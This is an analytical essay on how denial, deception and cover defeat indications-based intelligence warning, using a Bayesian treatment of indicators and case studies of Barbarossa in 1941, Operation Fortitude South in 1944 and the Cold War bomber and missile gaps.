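# Denial, deception and concealment as obstacles to indications-based warning

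## How indicators work and how an adversary defeats them

Intelligence services use indications-based warning to try to tell whether another state is about to attack. Analysts list in advance what an army and a government would have to do before a war, watch for those steps, and alert their leaders when they see enough of them. They also use the method to detect other threats, such as secret missile deployments, nuclear tests and breaches of arms treaties. Many states that expect foreign analysts to be watching have tried to defeat the method by hiding their preparations, staging false ones, or making real ones look routine.

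The first indicator lists date from the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) traces them to the early crises of the Cold War, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when American analysts began informally, and on a small scale, to list the kinds of activity that might precede hostilities. North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950 largely surprised the American agencies, and within weeks an interagency Watch Committee was meeting every week. Grabo was a senior researcher for that committee throughout its 25 years. She writes as an insider and is more hopeful than the social scientists she argues with, some of whom think warning failures are inevitable.

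### What an indicator list assumes

An indicator is an observable event that analysts expect to occur if an adversary is preparing a given action. When the event does occur, they have an indication, which is a symptom of what may come and no more than that. A short list for a ground attack, put together from the questions that Grabo treats as basic, might run:

- The army calls up reservists.
- Combat units leave their home stations for assembly areas or forward positions.
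- Fuel and ammunition follow them.
- The military requisitions civilian transport.
- Air, naval or missile units go on alert.
- The government imposes unusual military security, such as a ban on travel near the border.

The last entry is there because secrecy can itself leave a trace.

Every entry on an indicator list rests on two assumptions. The activity has to be visible, or an attack could go forward while the list stayed blank. It also has to be distinctive, meaning rare when no attack is coming, or the list would regularly produce false alarms. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, explains the underlying reasoning that as an adversary moves toward his true goal, analysts assume his preparations will act as tip-offs to it.

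The assumption is fair for a large land war. An army must move to a border before it can cross it, and Grabo holds that states do not normally make sudden, massive and disruptive preparations at a time of high tension without any intention of using force. Political indicators are much weaker. A government needs to take very few political steps before it attacks, and the optional ones, such as threats and belligerent propaganda, are ambiguous and harder to count than tanks. Timing is a problem even with military indicators, because the most visible troop movements may finish well before the supplies are in place, and a leadership that still hopes to get its way by diplomacy may hold a ready army back for weeks. A full list of indicators is therefore better evidence that an adversary could attack than that it will.

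A warning is a judgment, given to someone who can act on it, that a threatening action is likely, so even a full list of indicators is not a warning by itself. Grabo calls it an axiom that a warning that exists only in the analyst's mind is useless; the decision-maker has to receive it, know that he has received it, and trust it enough to act. An adversary can therefore succeed by keeping the decision-maker unconvinced until the attack begins, even if some analysts are not fooled.

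### Denial, deception and cover

Denial means keeping true information from an observer by secrecy, camouflage, silence or timing. Closed societies practice a good deal of it every day through press censorship and restricted military districts. Deception means causing an observer to believe something false. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) makes the same distinction. Deceptive material can be true. In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020), a history of American efforts to counter foreign deception, former CIA analyst Bruce includes information that is "true but tailored".

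Daniel and colleagues point out that deception also requires belief, since someone whose false story nobody accepts has lied but has deceived no one. In their account, the deceiver aims first to shape what the target believes, through that to change what the target does, and finally to benefit from that change. By that standard, a ruse that convinces enemy analysts but doesn't change what the enemy does has failed.

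Deception in practice requires denial, because a false story is believable only while the truth stays hidden. An army that claims to be on maneuvers must hide its attack orders. It must also hide the deception itself, because an observer who learns that a particular threat is a sham can rule it out and look harder at what remains. A government can, however, practice denial alone by hiding something and offering no story about it.

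Information reaches the observer through channels such as satellites, radio intercepts, diplomats, spies and newspapers. The deceiver feeds signals into these channels, hoping the observer will assemble them into indicators. In an example from Daniel and colleagues, a news item places a general away on other business, military radio traffic is thin, and a photograph shows ships unloading cargo. Together these suggest that no amphibious attack is near, since the general would lead it, the radios would be busy and the ships would be loading. The deceiver chose these signals by taking the indicators the observer would expect before an attack and planting evidence of the opposite.

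A deceptive signal may never arrive, the channel may garble it, or the target may misread or dismiss it. Godson and Wirtz therefore say that a deception campaign needs feedback, as well as an overall plan, usable channels and knowledge of how the target sees the world.

American officers often use "cover and deception" loosely to mean "hide and deceive", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989). In the stricter sense, closer to a spy's cover story, cover is an innocent explanation prepared for activity that cannot be hidden. Germany used this kind of cover in the late 1920s, when the Treaty of Versailles restricted its rearmament. Aircraft are hard to conceal once they fly, so Germany presented the first operational units of its new air force as "Advertising Squadrons" that supposedly did skywriting.

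### Classifying the methods

In *Cheating* (1982), J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley divide deception into hiding the real and showing the false, and find three ways of doing each. They drew on warfare, stage magic, sport and animal biology, and their scheme is the one later writers borrow most readily.

Masking makes a thing blend into its background or disappear. When Moscow wanted to move a noisy submarine from Murmansk to Cuba, the boat traveled the whole way directly beneath a merchant ship, whose sound covered its own for at least part of the voyage. Repackaging disguises a thing as something else. Chinese forces entering the Korean War gave each unit a lower designation, so that a corps passed for a division and a division for a regiment. Dazzling confuses an observer who already knows that the thing exists. General Patton's staff could not hide the Third Army's move north to relieve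 Bastogne in 1944, because the radio traffic alone would have revealed it, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", four of them fictitious.

Mimicking, inventing and decoying are ways of showing something false. Mimicking copies a feature of something real. Before Liège in August 1914, a German assault force of about 20,000 men drew its units from five corps and wore the patches of all five. The Belgians took it for 150,000 men and withdrew their infantry screen from the fortress. Inventing creates something new. In the Second World War, the British dressed a corpse as an officer who had never existed and let it wash up in Spain with misleading papers for the Germans to find. Decoying gives the observer another possibility to worry about, as a quarterback does when he looks left and runs right. The US Marines' feint of an amphibious landing in the 1991 Gulf War, which Godson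 and Wirtz mention among American deceptions, fits this type.

These types overlap. Bell and Whaley classify the biblical story of a token Israelite force that retreats and draws the Canaanites into a marsh as inventing, but decoying seems at least as good an answer. Whaley claimed elsewhere that every deception pairs one of three ways of hiding with one of three ways of showing, and he sorted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into the nine resulting combinations. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) observed that nobody yet knew whether independent judges would sort the tricks the same way, and that the worth of any such taxonomy depends on what the user wants it for. Warning analysts can use this one as a checklist, taking each entry on an indicator list and asking how an adversary might mask it, repackage it, and so on. Deception planners use it to design deceptions,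 and Pappa and Dirie (2025) still took it as the starting point of their design process in a paper for a cyber warfare conference.

Daniel and colleagues sort deceptions by their effect on the target's mind. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so he waits for more information or spreads his forces to cover every possibility. Plan Barclay used it to protect the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The British threatened several other Mediterranean targets and then twice postponed the imaginary landings, and German testimony after the war suggests the Germans were confused about both the place and the date. Misleading deception makes the target confident in one wrong answer. Hitler used it in May 1940, when he persuaded the Allies that his main thrust would come through Holland and Belgium. They massed their armies to meet it, and the Wehrmacht broke through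 far to the south at Sedan.

Misdirection and induced confusion are the ends of a scale. Pure misdirection is rare because prudent commanders keep something back for other contingencies, and a misleading plan often becomes an ambiguous one when the target does not commit himself. The distinction is most useful for judging what a deception has done. Delay and thinly spread forces suggest that the target was confused, while forces concentrated in the wrong place suggest that he was misled. The US Army has adopted the same distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Deception* reported that Army planners expect ambiguous deception to cause delay and "operational paralysis."

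Maskirovka is a Soviet, and later Russian, doctrine that combines camouflage, secrecy, decoys and disinformation in one planned effort. *Maskirovka* (1982), a study from Texas A&M University, translated the term as "camouflage, concealment and deception". According to Bruce, a directive that President Reagan signed in 1983 described strategic maskirovka as extending to Soviet capabilities, actions and intentions, a definition that covers arms-control diplomacy as well as tank parks. This was an American reading of a Soviet doctrine, written by officials who already suspected large-scale deception, but there were physical cases to support it. Near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, the Soviet Union built deep underground command posts for its wartime leadership and made them look from the outside like research facilities. American analysts did not establish what they were until the early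 1980s. For a warning analyst, the doctrine means that a camouflaged site, a planted rumor and a diplomatic assurance may all be parts of the same deception, in which case their agreement proves little.

### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move an analyst's opinion. Grabo lists it among the techniques that force people to weigh each item separately, including the items they would rather ignore. In odds form it reads:

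*odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an attack is coming, divided by its probability if no attack is coming. An indicator list assumes that the signs of an attack are visible, which makes the first probability high, and distinctive, which makes the second low.

In an invented case, the chance of attack in a given period is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The indicator appears in 80% of the periods that end in attack and in 10% of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so a sighting moves the odds to 8 to 19, a chance of about 30%. Equivalently, of 100 such periods, 5 lead to attack and 4 of those show the indicator, while 9 or 10 of the 95 quiet periods also show it. When attacks are rare, even a good indicator can produce more false alarms than true ones.

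The absence of a sign is also evidence. The sign is absent in 20% of attacks and 90% of quiet periods, a ratio of 20 ÷ 90, so its absence lowers the chance of attack to about 1.2%.

The adversary could interfere in three ways. He could hide his preparations well enough that the sign shows in, say, only 20% of attacks, hold so many exercises that it shows in 50% of quiet periods, or do both.

| Situation | Sign appears in attacks | Sign appears in quiet periods | Chance of attack if seen | Chance of attack if not seen |
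|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Denial | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Frequent exercises | 80% | 50% | 8% | 2.1% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 2.1% | 8% |

Under denial, a quiet border should leave the analyst's estimate at about 4.5%, almost where it started. If he does not know about the denial, he will keep using the first row and report 1.2%, understating the danger by a factor of nearly four. In the bottom row, the adversary exercises constantly and hides his real preparations, so activity should slightly lower the analyst's estimate of the danger and quiet should raise it. An analyst who still relies on the first row will adjust his estimate in the wrong direction whichever he observes.

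Real wars are too few and too different from one another to yield frequencies like these, so the inputs are judgments. Analysts may reasonably distrust a percentage built on them, but the rule still shows the direction of the error and gives some idea of its size.

### Three attacks on a warning system

The ratio has a top and a bottom, and the analyst has to estimate both. That gives an adversary three things to aim at.

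The adversary can suppress the sign, which lowers the top number. Masking is the most direct way to do this, but it has to block every route by which the observer might learn the truth. *Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers*, an article on computer security whose model carries over to other fields, lists three routes, which are direct observation, investigation from evidence, and learning from other people. Camouflage nets may hide preparations from a satellite, but they don't hide the fuel trains or stop a deserter from talking. Suppression therefore gets harder as the preparations get larger, and it works better for a few missiles than for an army group. When it succeeds, it falsely reassures the observer, which can be harmful even when the probability of attack seems low. Grabo thinks that a judgment in early December 1941 of even a 10% chance of attack on Pearl Harbor would probably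 have led the United States to disperse its fleet.

An adversary can also weaken an indicator by making the sign common even when no attack is coming. A real exercise does this as well as a sham one. An analyst who knows that an adversary is suppressing a sign can stop treating its absence as reassuring. Knowing that the sign has been made common helps much less, because the indicator has lost most of its value and the analyst needs a different one. In the worked case, the sign now appears in about 52 periods out of 100, and only four of those involve an attack. Few leaders would mobilize 52 times. Adversaries exploit this reluctance through conditioning, in which they repeat a threatening activity harmlessly until observers treat it as routine.

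The same reasoning applies to places and dates. Plan Barclay made the signs of a landing fit several targets about equally well, so no single sign could identify Sicily as the target. The German ruse of 1940 instead made the signs fit the wrong route better than the right one.

An adversary can also use cover, which means leaving the sign in plain view and giving a false explanation for it. Suppose the analyst sees troops moving to the border and the other government announces maneuvers. If he accepts the announcement and treats the movement as something that happens in half of all quiet periods, his estimate of the probability of attack drops from 30% to 8%. But an attacker would make the same announcement. If an attacker is as likely to make it as a government whose army really is on maneuvers, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate should stay at 30%.

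A single false explanation can also account for many signs. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise a 5% chance of attack to 77%, and analysts keep long lists of indicators partly in the hope that evidence will accumulate this way. But an army on maneuvers also calls up reservists, empties its barracks, moves fuel forward and fills the roads with requisitioned trucks. An observer who believes the army is only on maneuvers has an innocent explanation for nearly every indicator on the list, so he learns almost nothing from seeing another one.

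## Deception that fits what the target already believes: 1941 and 1944

By early 1941 Hitler had decided to invade the Soviet Union, in an operation codenamed Barbarossa. Germany could keep the date and the orders secret, but Soviet agents and border guards would see an army of millions assembling along the frontier. The Germans therefore gave Moscow innocent explanations for the army's presence, and added new ones as it grew.

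### Cover stories for Barbarossa

Germany's early deception stories were about invading Britain, which Stalin was ready to believe because he was certain that Hitler would not turn east before settling the war in the west. In February 1941 the German High Command began Operations Shark and Harpoon, sham preparations for landings from France and Norway. According to Ziemke's *Stalin Deceived*, the operations were meant to disguise a deployment that was bound to become more visible, and their intended audience included Germany's prospective allies.

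Germany still had to explain the troops already in the east, and Hitler seems to have done some of this himself. Steury (2006), reviewing David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, summarizes two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin that Murphy, a retired CIA officer, found in published Russian sources. Hitler wrote that he was moving troops east to keep them away from British bombers and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain. This invited Stalin to see the troop movements as a deception aimed at Britain. The letters may not be genuine, though Steury finds them hard to dismiss.

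A third story explained the size of the force. The Germans spread word that they had massed the army to extort concessions and would issue an ultimatum before any fighting. An unsigned essay on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, which is not a strong source, argues that this gave Stalin a reason to discount even accurate reports of the build-up, because if Hitler meant to blackmail him, war was not inevitable.

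An army massed to frighten a neighbor looks much like an army massed to attack it, so each new German division fitted the story that Hitler was preparing to make demands. The story also implied that the demands would come before any attack. While Stalin waited for demands that Hitler never made, he could believe that war was not imminent and hope to avert it with concessions.

Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941, by one count Steury cites. Publishers Weekly's review of *What Stalin Knew* mentions detailed invasion plans from Soviet spies inside the German government, reports from agents in Eastern Europe who saw the troops heading east, and messages from Britain and the United States. On June 21 a German soldier named Alfred Liskov crossed the border and said the attack was hours away. Moscow alerted its border troops at midnight, too late to help them. Within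 several hours of sunrise the Germans had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of an American history of the campaign.

### Who deceived Stalin?

Whaley's *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) credits German deception for the surprise achieved in 1941, whereas many writers have blamed incompetent Soviet intelligence or Stalin's refusal to listen. Whaley thought that Hitler's deception removed Stalin's uncertainty by making him confident that an ultimatum would precede any attack, so he stopped weighing the alternatives. This differs from the common account of surprise attacks, drawn from studies of Pearl Harbor, in which true signals get lost among irrelevant ones. In Daniel and colleagues' terms, Hitler's deception was the misleading kind, not the kind that increases ambiguity.

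Murphy's documents suggest that Stalin himself was responsible for the warning failure. Ivan Proskurov, who headed Soviet military intelligence until July 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views. According to a HistoryNet review of Murphy's book, Golikov also dismissed warnings of invasion as British or German disinformation. Stalin let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet territory because he feared provoking Hitler.

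The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whose argument Steury reports, emphasizes that Stalin wanted to use the years of peace with Germany to rebuild his army, and that he placed troops on the border more as "a demonstration of force" than as a defense. Because Stalin was using his own army to send a message, he could easily suppose that Hitler was doing the same.

Murphy may make the warnings look clearer than they were. *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, a thesis on the three main Soviet services, found that they collected numerous signals of attack but that the combined picture was muddled, conflicting and easy to discount. Steury accepts most of Murphy's case but similarly objects that some of the German movements Murphy counts as warnings, such as those of July 1940, may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Stalin also had reason to distrust Churchill, because Britain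 stood to gain if the Soviet Union joined the war.

These accounts are easier to combine than their advocates suggest. Michael Handel, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks in the 1970s, traced the confusion that hides an attack to the enemy's deception, the international situation, and the observer's own side. All three contributed here. The unfinished war with Britain made an attack in the east look irrational, Stalin's subordinates gave him what he wanted to read, and the ultimatum story let him keep his opinion while the German army grew. Steury fairly holds Stalin alone responsible for ignoring his intelligence, but that leaves open how much the German stories helped him ignore it.

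### Fortitude South, step by step

Three years later the British and Americans had an invasion army they could not hide. The Germans knew that landings in France were coming in 1944, but not where or when. Fortitude South, a main part of a larger plan called Bodyguard, was meant to convince them that the landings would come at the Pas de Calais, northeast of the real beaches in Normandy. German commanders already expected this because the Pas de Calais offered a more direct route to Germany, and Hitler considered it the most likely place.

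An article on HistoryNet explains that the Allies needed the Germans to expect the attack in the wrong place and to take the real attack, when it came, for a feint. The feint was plausible only if the Allies appeared to have enough troops for two invasions, so they had to persuade Hitler that their force was about twice its actual strength.

The Allies began by inventing the First US Army Group (FUSAG), which was supposedly based in Kent and Essex, across the water from Calais, under General Patton, whose reputation made him a natural choice to lead an invasion. MI5's *Agent GARBO* puts its fictional strength at 11 divisions, or 150,000 men. False radio traffic suggested an army assembling in Kent, while the real invasion force gathered farther west.

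German spies in Britain should have been able to expose this, but by then the British had caught all of them or turned them into double agents. The most valuable double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who had offered himself to German intelligence in order to betray it. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories. They also spent years making Garbo believable. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he posted an accurate report of a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage, timed to arrive too late to be useful. His German controllers apologized for the delay and called his reports magnificent.

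From January 1944 until the landings, Garbo and his controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages. His network and the other double agents seldom stated the conclusion outright. They reported small details, such as a unit's badge or a troop movement, and let German officers piece together FUSAG themselves.

The Allies could also check whether the deception was working. British codebreakers were reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, which the Germans believed was unbreakable. English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* notes that the planners could therefore plant a story and then read how the Germans responded.

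This mattered because deceivers judge their own work poorly. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), which applies experimental psychology to the subject, observes that planners overestimate how clear their message is because they have sat through the meetings and know what to look for. The target may miss the clue altogether, or give weight to something the planners thought trivial. With feedback, planners can find this out and repeat, change or drop the clue. Bacon's *Second World War Deception* lists feedback among seven reasons six Allied operations succeeded, along with control of all the key channels. The study concerns effective deceptions, so it cannot show which of the seven a deceiver could do without.

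### Why the story held after June 6

The deception survived the Normandy landing, despite the landing's size, because the Allies had prepared the Germans to see it as a diversion from a main attack at Calais. A German officer who expected that attack would also expect a first landing elsewhere, so the news from Normandy did little to help him distinguish the truth from the false story.

Garbo had arranged to send an urgent message at 3 a.m. on June 6, the morning of the invasion, with news that troops were about to leave for France, but the German radio operator was not listening then. When German officers saw the next day what they had missed, they thought more highly of Garbo, who scolded them for negligence.

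On June 9 Garbo sent a long report for the German High Command. He said that Patton's army group had not moved from southeast England and that the Normandy landings were meant to help the coming assault on Calais succeed. The first claim was bound to hold up, because the army group did not exist and so could not be seen boarding ships. According to MI5, the Germans kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August, and Field Marshal von Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy. *Fortitude South*, an account of the operation, says that Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports when he described his meetings with Field Marshal Keitel.

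The planners also had to explain why no attack had come at Calais. According to the encyclopedia article *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, they revised the story in late June. In the new version, the Normandy campaign was going badly, so Eisenhower had taken units from FUSAG to reinforce it and would rebuild the group with new American formations for a landing toward the end of July. This explained to the Germans both the delay and the appearance of supposed FUSAG units in Normandy.

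### Magruder's principle and the psychology behind it

Both deceptions relied on the rule that it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change one. American deception specialists later named it Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who in 1862 paraded a small force in front of an opponent who already tended to think he was outnumbered.

Heuer explains that the less clear the evidence is, the more an observer's expectations determine what he sees in it. Warning analysts usually start on a problem when the evidence is least clear, and their first impressions persist. In an experiment by Bruner and Potter in 1964, people who had first seen a blurred picture had trouble recognizing it even after it became sharper.

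Reports also arrive one at a time. Each is too weak to overturn the prevailing view, so the analyst fits it into that view or sets it aside, and rarely reconsiders all the reports together. Heuer adds that people tend to either accept or reject what an unreliable source reports. Once they reject a report, they stop considering it, although they should still give it some weight.

Dismissing warnings one at a time can discard a lot of evidence. Suppose ten independent warnings each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. One of them alone would raise a 5% chance of attack to about 7%, but all ten together should raise it to about 75%. An analyst who dismisses each one as it arrives stays at 5%. The warnings Stalin received were not independent, and some were German plants, but dismissing them one at a time would still have kept him from seeing whatever they showed together.

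Beliefs can survive the loss of the evidence that created them. In 1975, Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them false scores. Participants went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the experimenters told them the scores had been fixed in advance. Heuer compares this to a case in which the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents to make the others more credible. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however blatant his behavior became. A leak may therefore harm a deception less than its planners fear.

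Suspicion is not a reliable defense against deception. Someone on guard against it becomes more skeptical of all his evidence and so relies more on what he already believed. The reports he rejects as planted will mostly be those that don't fit his beliefs. This partly explains how Hitler could deceive a man as distrustful as Stalin, who applied his distrust to the warnings.

The same habits make it harder to deceive a target whose mind has to be changed. In that case, Heuer recommends starting with strong, obvious evidence and quickly following it with support, because people overlook or forget early hints that don't fit what they believe. Fortitude's planners did nearly the opposite, feeding the Germans small pieces of evidence over months. This probably worked because the evidence pointed to Calais, where the Germans already expected an invasion.

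Most of Heuer's evidence comes from laboratory research, and he concedes that it is hard to show that a particular bias caused a particular historical mistake. Whaley's survey of past cases gives the principle some historical support, because most of the deceptions in it exploited the target's preconceptions.

One remedy is for analysts to trust the indicators over the theory, as Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed in 1976 after studying five surprise attacks. These included Barbarossa and the 1973 attack on Israel, whose analysts had assumed that the Arabs would not fight without adequate airpower. In all five cases, officials discounted signs of preparation. Heuer replies that Ben-Zvi left out the occasions when analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as maneuvers or bluff. Giving indicators more weight in every case would also produce more false alarms.

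### What if there had been no deception?

If the Germans already expected a landing at Calais, Fortitude may have changed little. Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day deception* (2009) that other factors contributed as much or more to the victory and that the Allies could have won without Fortitude. A HistoryNet column that accepts her argument stresses one of those factors, the Allied bombing of the French transport network. The damage was so severe that the German Fifteenth Army, which held the Pas de Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever its orders.

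The column's conclusion that Garbo at best reinforced what the Germans believed seems too modest for the weeks after June 6. Geography could lead a German officer to expect the first landing at Calais, but he had reason to expect a second landing after Normandy only if he also thought that the Allies had a large army in reserve, and the Allies had invented much of that army. Rommel's proposal shows that moving the divisions was a real possibility. The British official history of wartime intelligence says only that their intervention "might have tipped the balance". Fortitude probably prolonged a mistake that would otherwise have faded during June, though Barbier's point about the railways limits how much this helped the Allies.

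The German deception of 1941 is harder to assess. Without any planted story, Stalin would still have believed that Hitler would finish with Britain first, and Golikov would still have told him so. He would have lacked a ready explanation for the army on his border, and might have put his forces on alert days earlier instead of at midnight. But leaders can make errors this large with little help from an enemy. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish leader Mannerheim that before the invasion he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. Steury attributes that misjudgment to Hitler's own preconceptions and to poor German intelligence.

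## Exaggerated strength: the bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

From the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union made its bombers and missiles look more numerous than they were. Unlike the army group the Allies invented in 1944, this did not cover a real attack. It was strategic exaggeration, making a capability look larger or closer to ready than it is. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "deterrence on the cheap", since they may make a rival cautious without the expense of real weapons. The warning analyst sees plenty of signs and has to work out how little capability may lie behind them.

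### Counting bombers over Moscow

At the May Day parade of 1954 the Soviet Union showed a single new four-engine jet bomber, which Western officers called the Bison. A year later American observers saw as many as ten flying together in rehearsals for the next parade. A briefing for President Eisenhower's advisers that April, the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), concluded that the program was well ahead of earlier estimates, which had put the start of series production in the third quarter of the year.

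The larger shock came on July 13, at Moscow's Aviation Day display, when American air attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that a country able to fly 28 Bisons at once had built about twice that many, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the period.

According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past repeatedly in different formations, and those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. If so, the Air Force's doubling rule led it to estimate 56 bombers when there were only ten. The repeated flypast is the best-known part of the story, but Kaplan notes that analysts suggested it only years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

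The Air Force also estimated how many Bisons the Soviets could build. Its analysts used captured German reconnaissance photographs to work out the floor space of the Fili plant in Moscow, which built the bombers. They assumed that the plant used the space efficiently, worked two shifts, and sped up over time along the "learning curve" of American aircraft makers, and that a second plant would follow. According to American targeting studies, the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit their presumed targets, and the production figures came out close to that. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies accordingly judged that the Soviets could have 500 such bombers within four or five years. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

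Economic analysts at the CIA, under Edward Proctor, checked this against the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They found Bisons whose numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. A second set of numbers showed when each aircraft was built, and the dates left no time for the plant to have built the missing ones. The plant was therefore building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force objected that the sample was too small to overturn everything else it knew.

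In the summer of 1956, the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made its first five flights over the Soviet Union. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison heavy bombers. The joint estimates came down more slowly and, according to the CIA history, remained significantly too high until the end of 1957. By its count, the Soviet Union never built as many as 100 Bisons, and it kept about 100 Bears, which were turboprop heavy bombers, in service.

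### From bombers to missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Kaplan argues that this settled the bomber dispute without forcing anyone to reconsider what the Soviets wanted, because analysts could go on believing that Moscow was building a huge force to attack the United States and had switched to missiles. The first large missile estimate, late that year, forecast 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner under a crash program. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had reused its bomber figure for missiles.

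The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June, a paper by the CIA's missile analysts accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975).

The estimate that the Soviets were about to deploy 100 ICBMs didn't fit the number of known tests. In August 1958 the CIA knew of only six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, believed from his company's experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. Accepting the estimate, he reasoned that the CIA must be missing tests. The CIA gradually concluded instead that the estimate was wrong. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958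 and July 1959, but by August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel judged that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

The agencies still could not agree on numbers, and their August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The table lists the main forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers, mostly taken from Parkinson and Potter, with the true counts that analysts established later. The August 1960 figures come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

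| Date and source of forecast | Launchers, mid-1961 | Launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
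| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (at that date) | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual** | **4** | **91** |

The Army and Navy came closest in 1960, and even they forecast more than ten times the true number for the following summer.

### Why nobody could rule the missiles out

In an open country, reporters, foreign visitors and budget documents soon contradict a government's boasts about its weapons. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and its secret police dealt harshly with citizens who talked to them. David (2020) writes in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* that before satellites, the United States missed practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough. The CIA history describes Soviet bases, deployed weapons and factories as almost invisible except at events the authorities controlled, such as the May Day parade.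 American analysts prized these events because they had little other evidence.

Because the Soviets were secretive, people who believed in a large missile force could also explain why searches found nothing. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. No sign of such an effort had appeared. In April 1960 an interagency group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam, and judged four others possible and none probable. The Air Force replied that American collection was missing the evidence. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, gave briefings on missiles that the Soviets had supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

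The Air Force's answer was defensible in 1960. Finding nothing proves little when the sources would probably have missed the force anyway, as with a border that looks quiet when an adversary is hiding its preparations. U-2 flights had covered too little of the country for photographs alone to settle the matter. Inlow's missing workers were stronger evidence, because half a million people are much harder to hide than a launch pad, but nobody could say how much of the workers' activity American intelligence would have detected.

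American secrecy also made the exaggeration harder to correct. Senator Stuart Symington, who led the public accusations that Eisenhower was letting the Soviets get ahead, did not know about the U-2, and Eisenhower would not tell him. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, received only the Air Force's estimates. They tested their conclusions against what they thought were cautious assumptions of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, unaware that some agencies were predicting 50.

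### What the satellites found

On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, which ended the flights over their country. That August, Corona, a secret American satellite program, returned its first film. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but Bird and Bird report that one satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

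The first film contained no direct evidence about ICBM deployment, and the estimate of June 1961 remained cautious. Its drafters could not tell whether they had found so few sites because Soviet security was good or because there were few to find. Photographs from June and July then showed two ICBM complexes and ruled out many suspected sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, had already told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, but Parkinson and Potter say his word alone would not have been enough.

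The September 21 estimate, preserved in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. It explained that the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Many of the tests that American analysts had taken as preparation for a large deployment were real, but the Soviets barely deployed the missile being tested.

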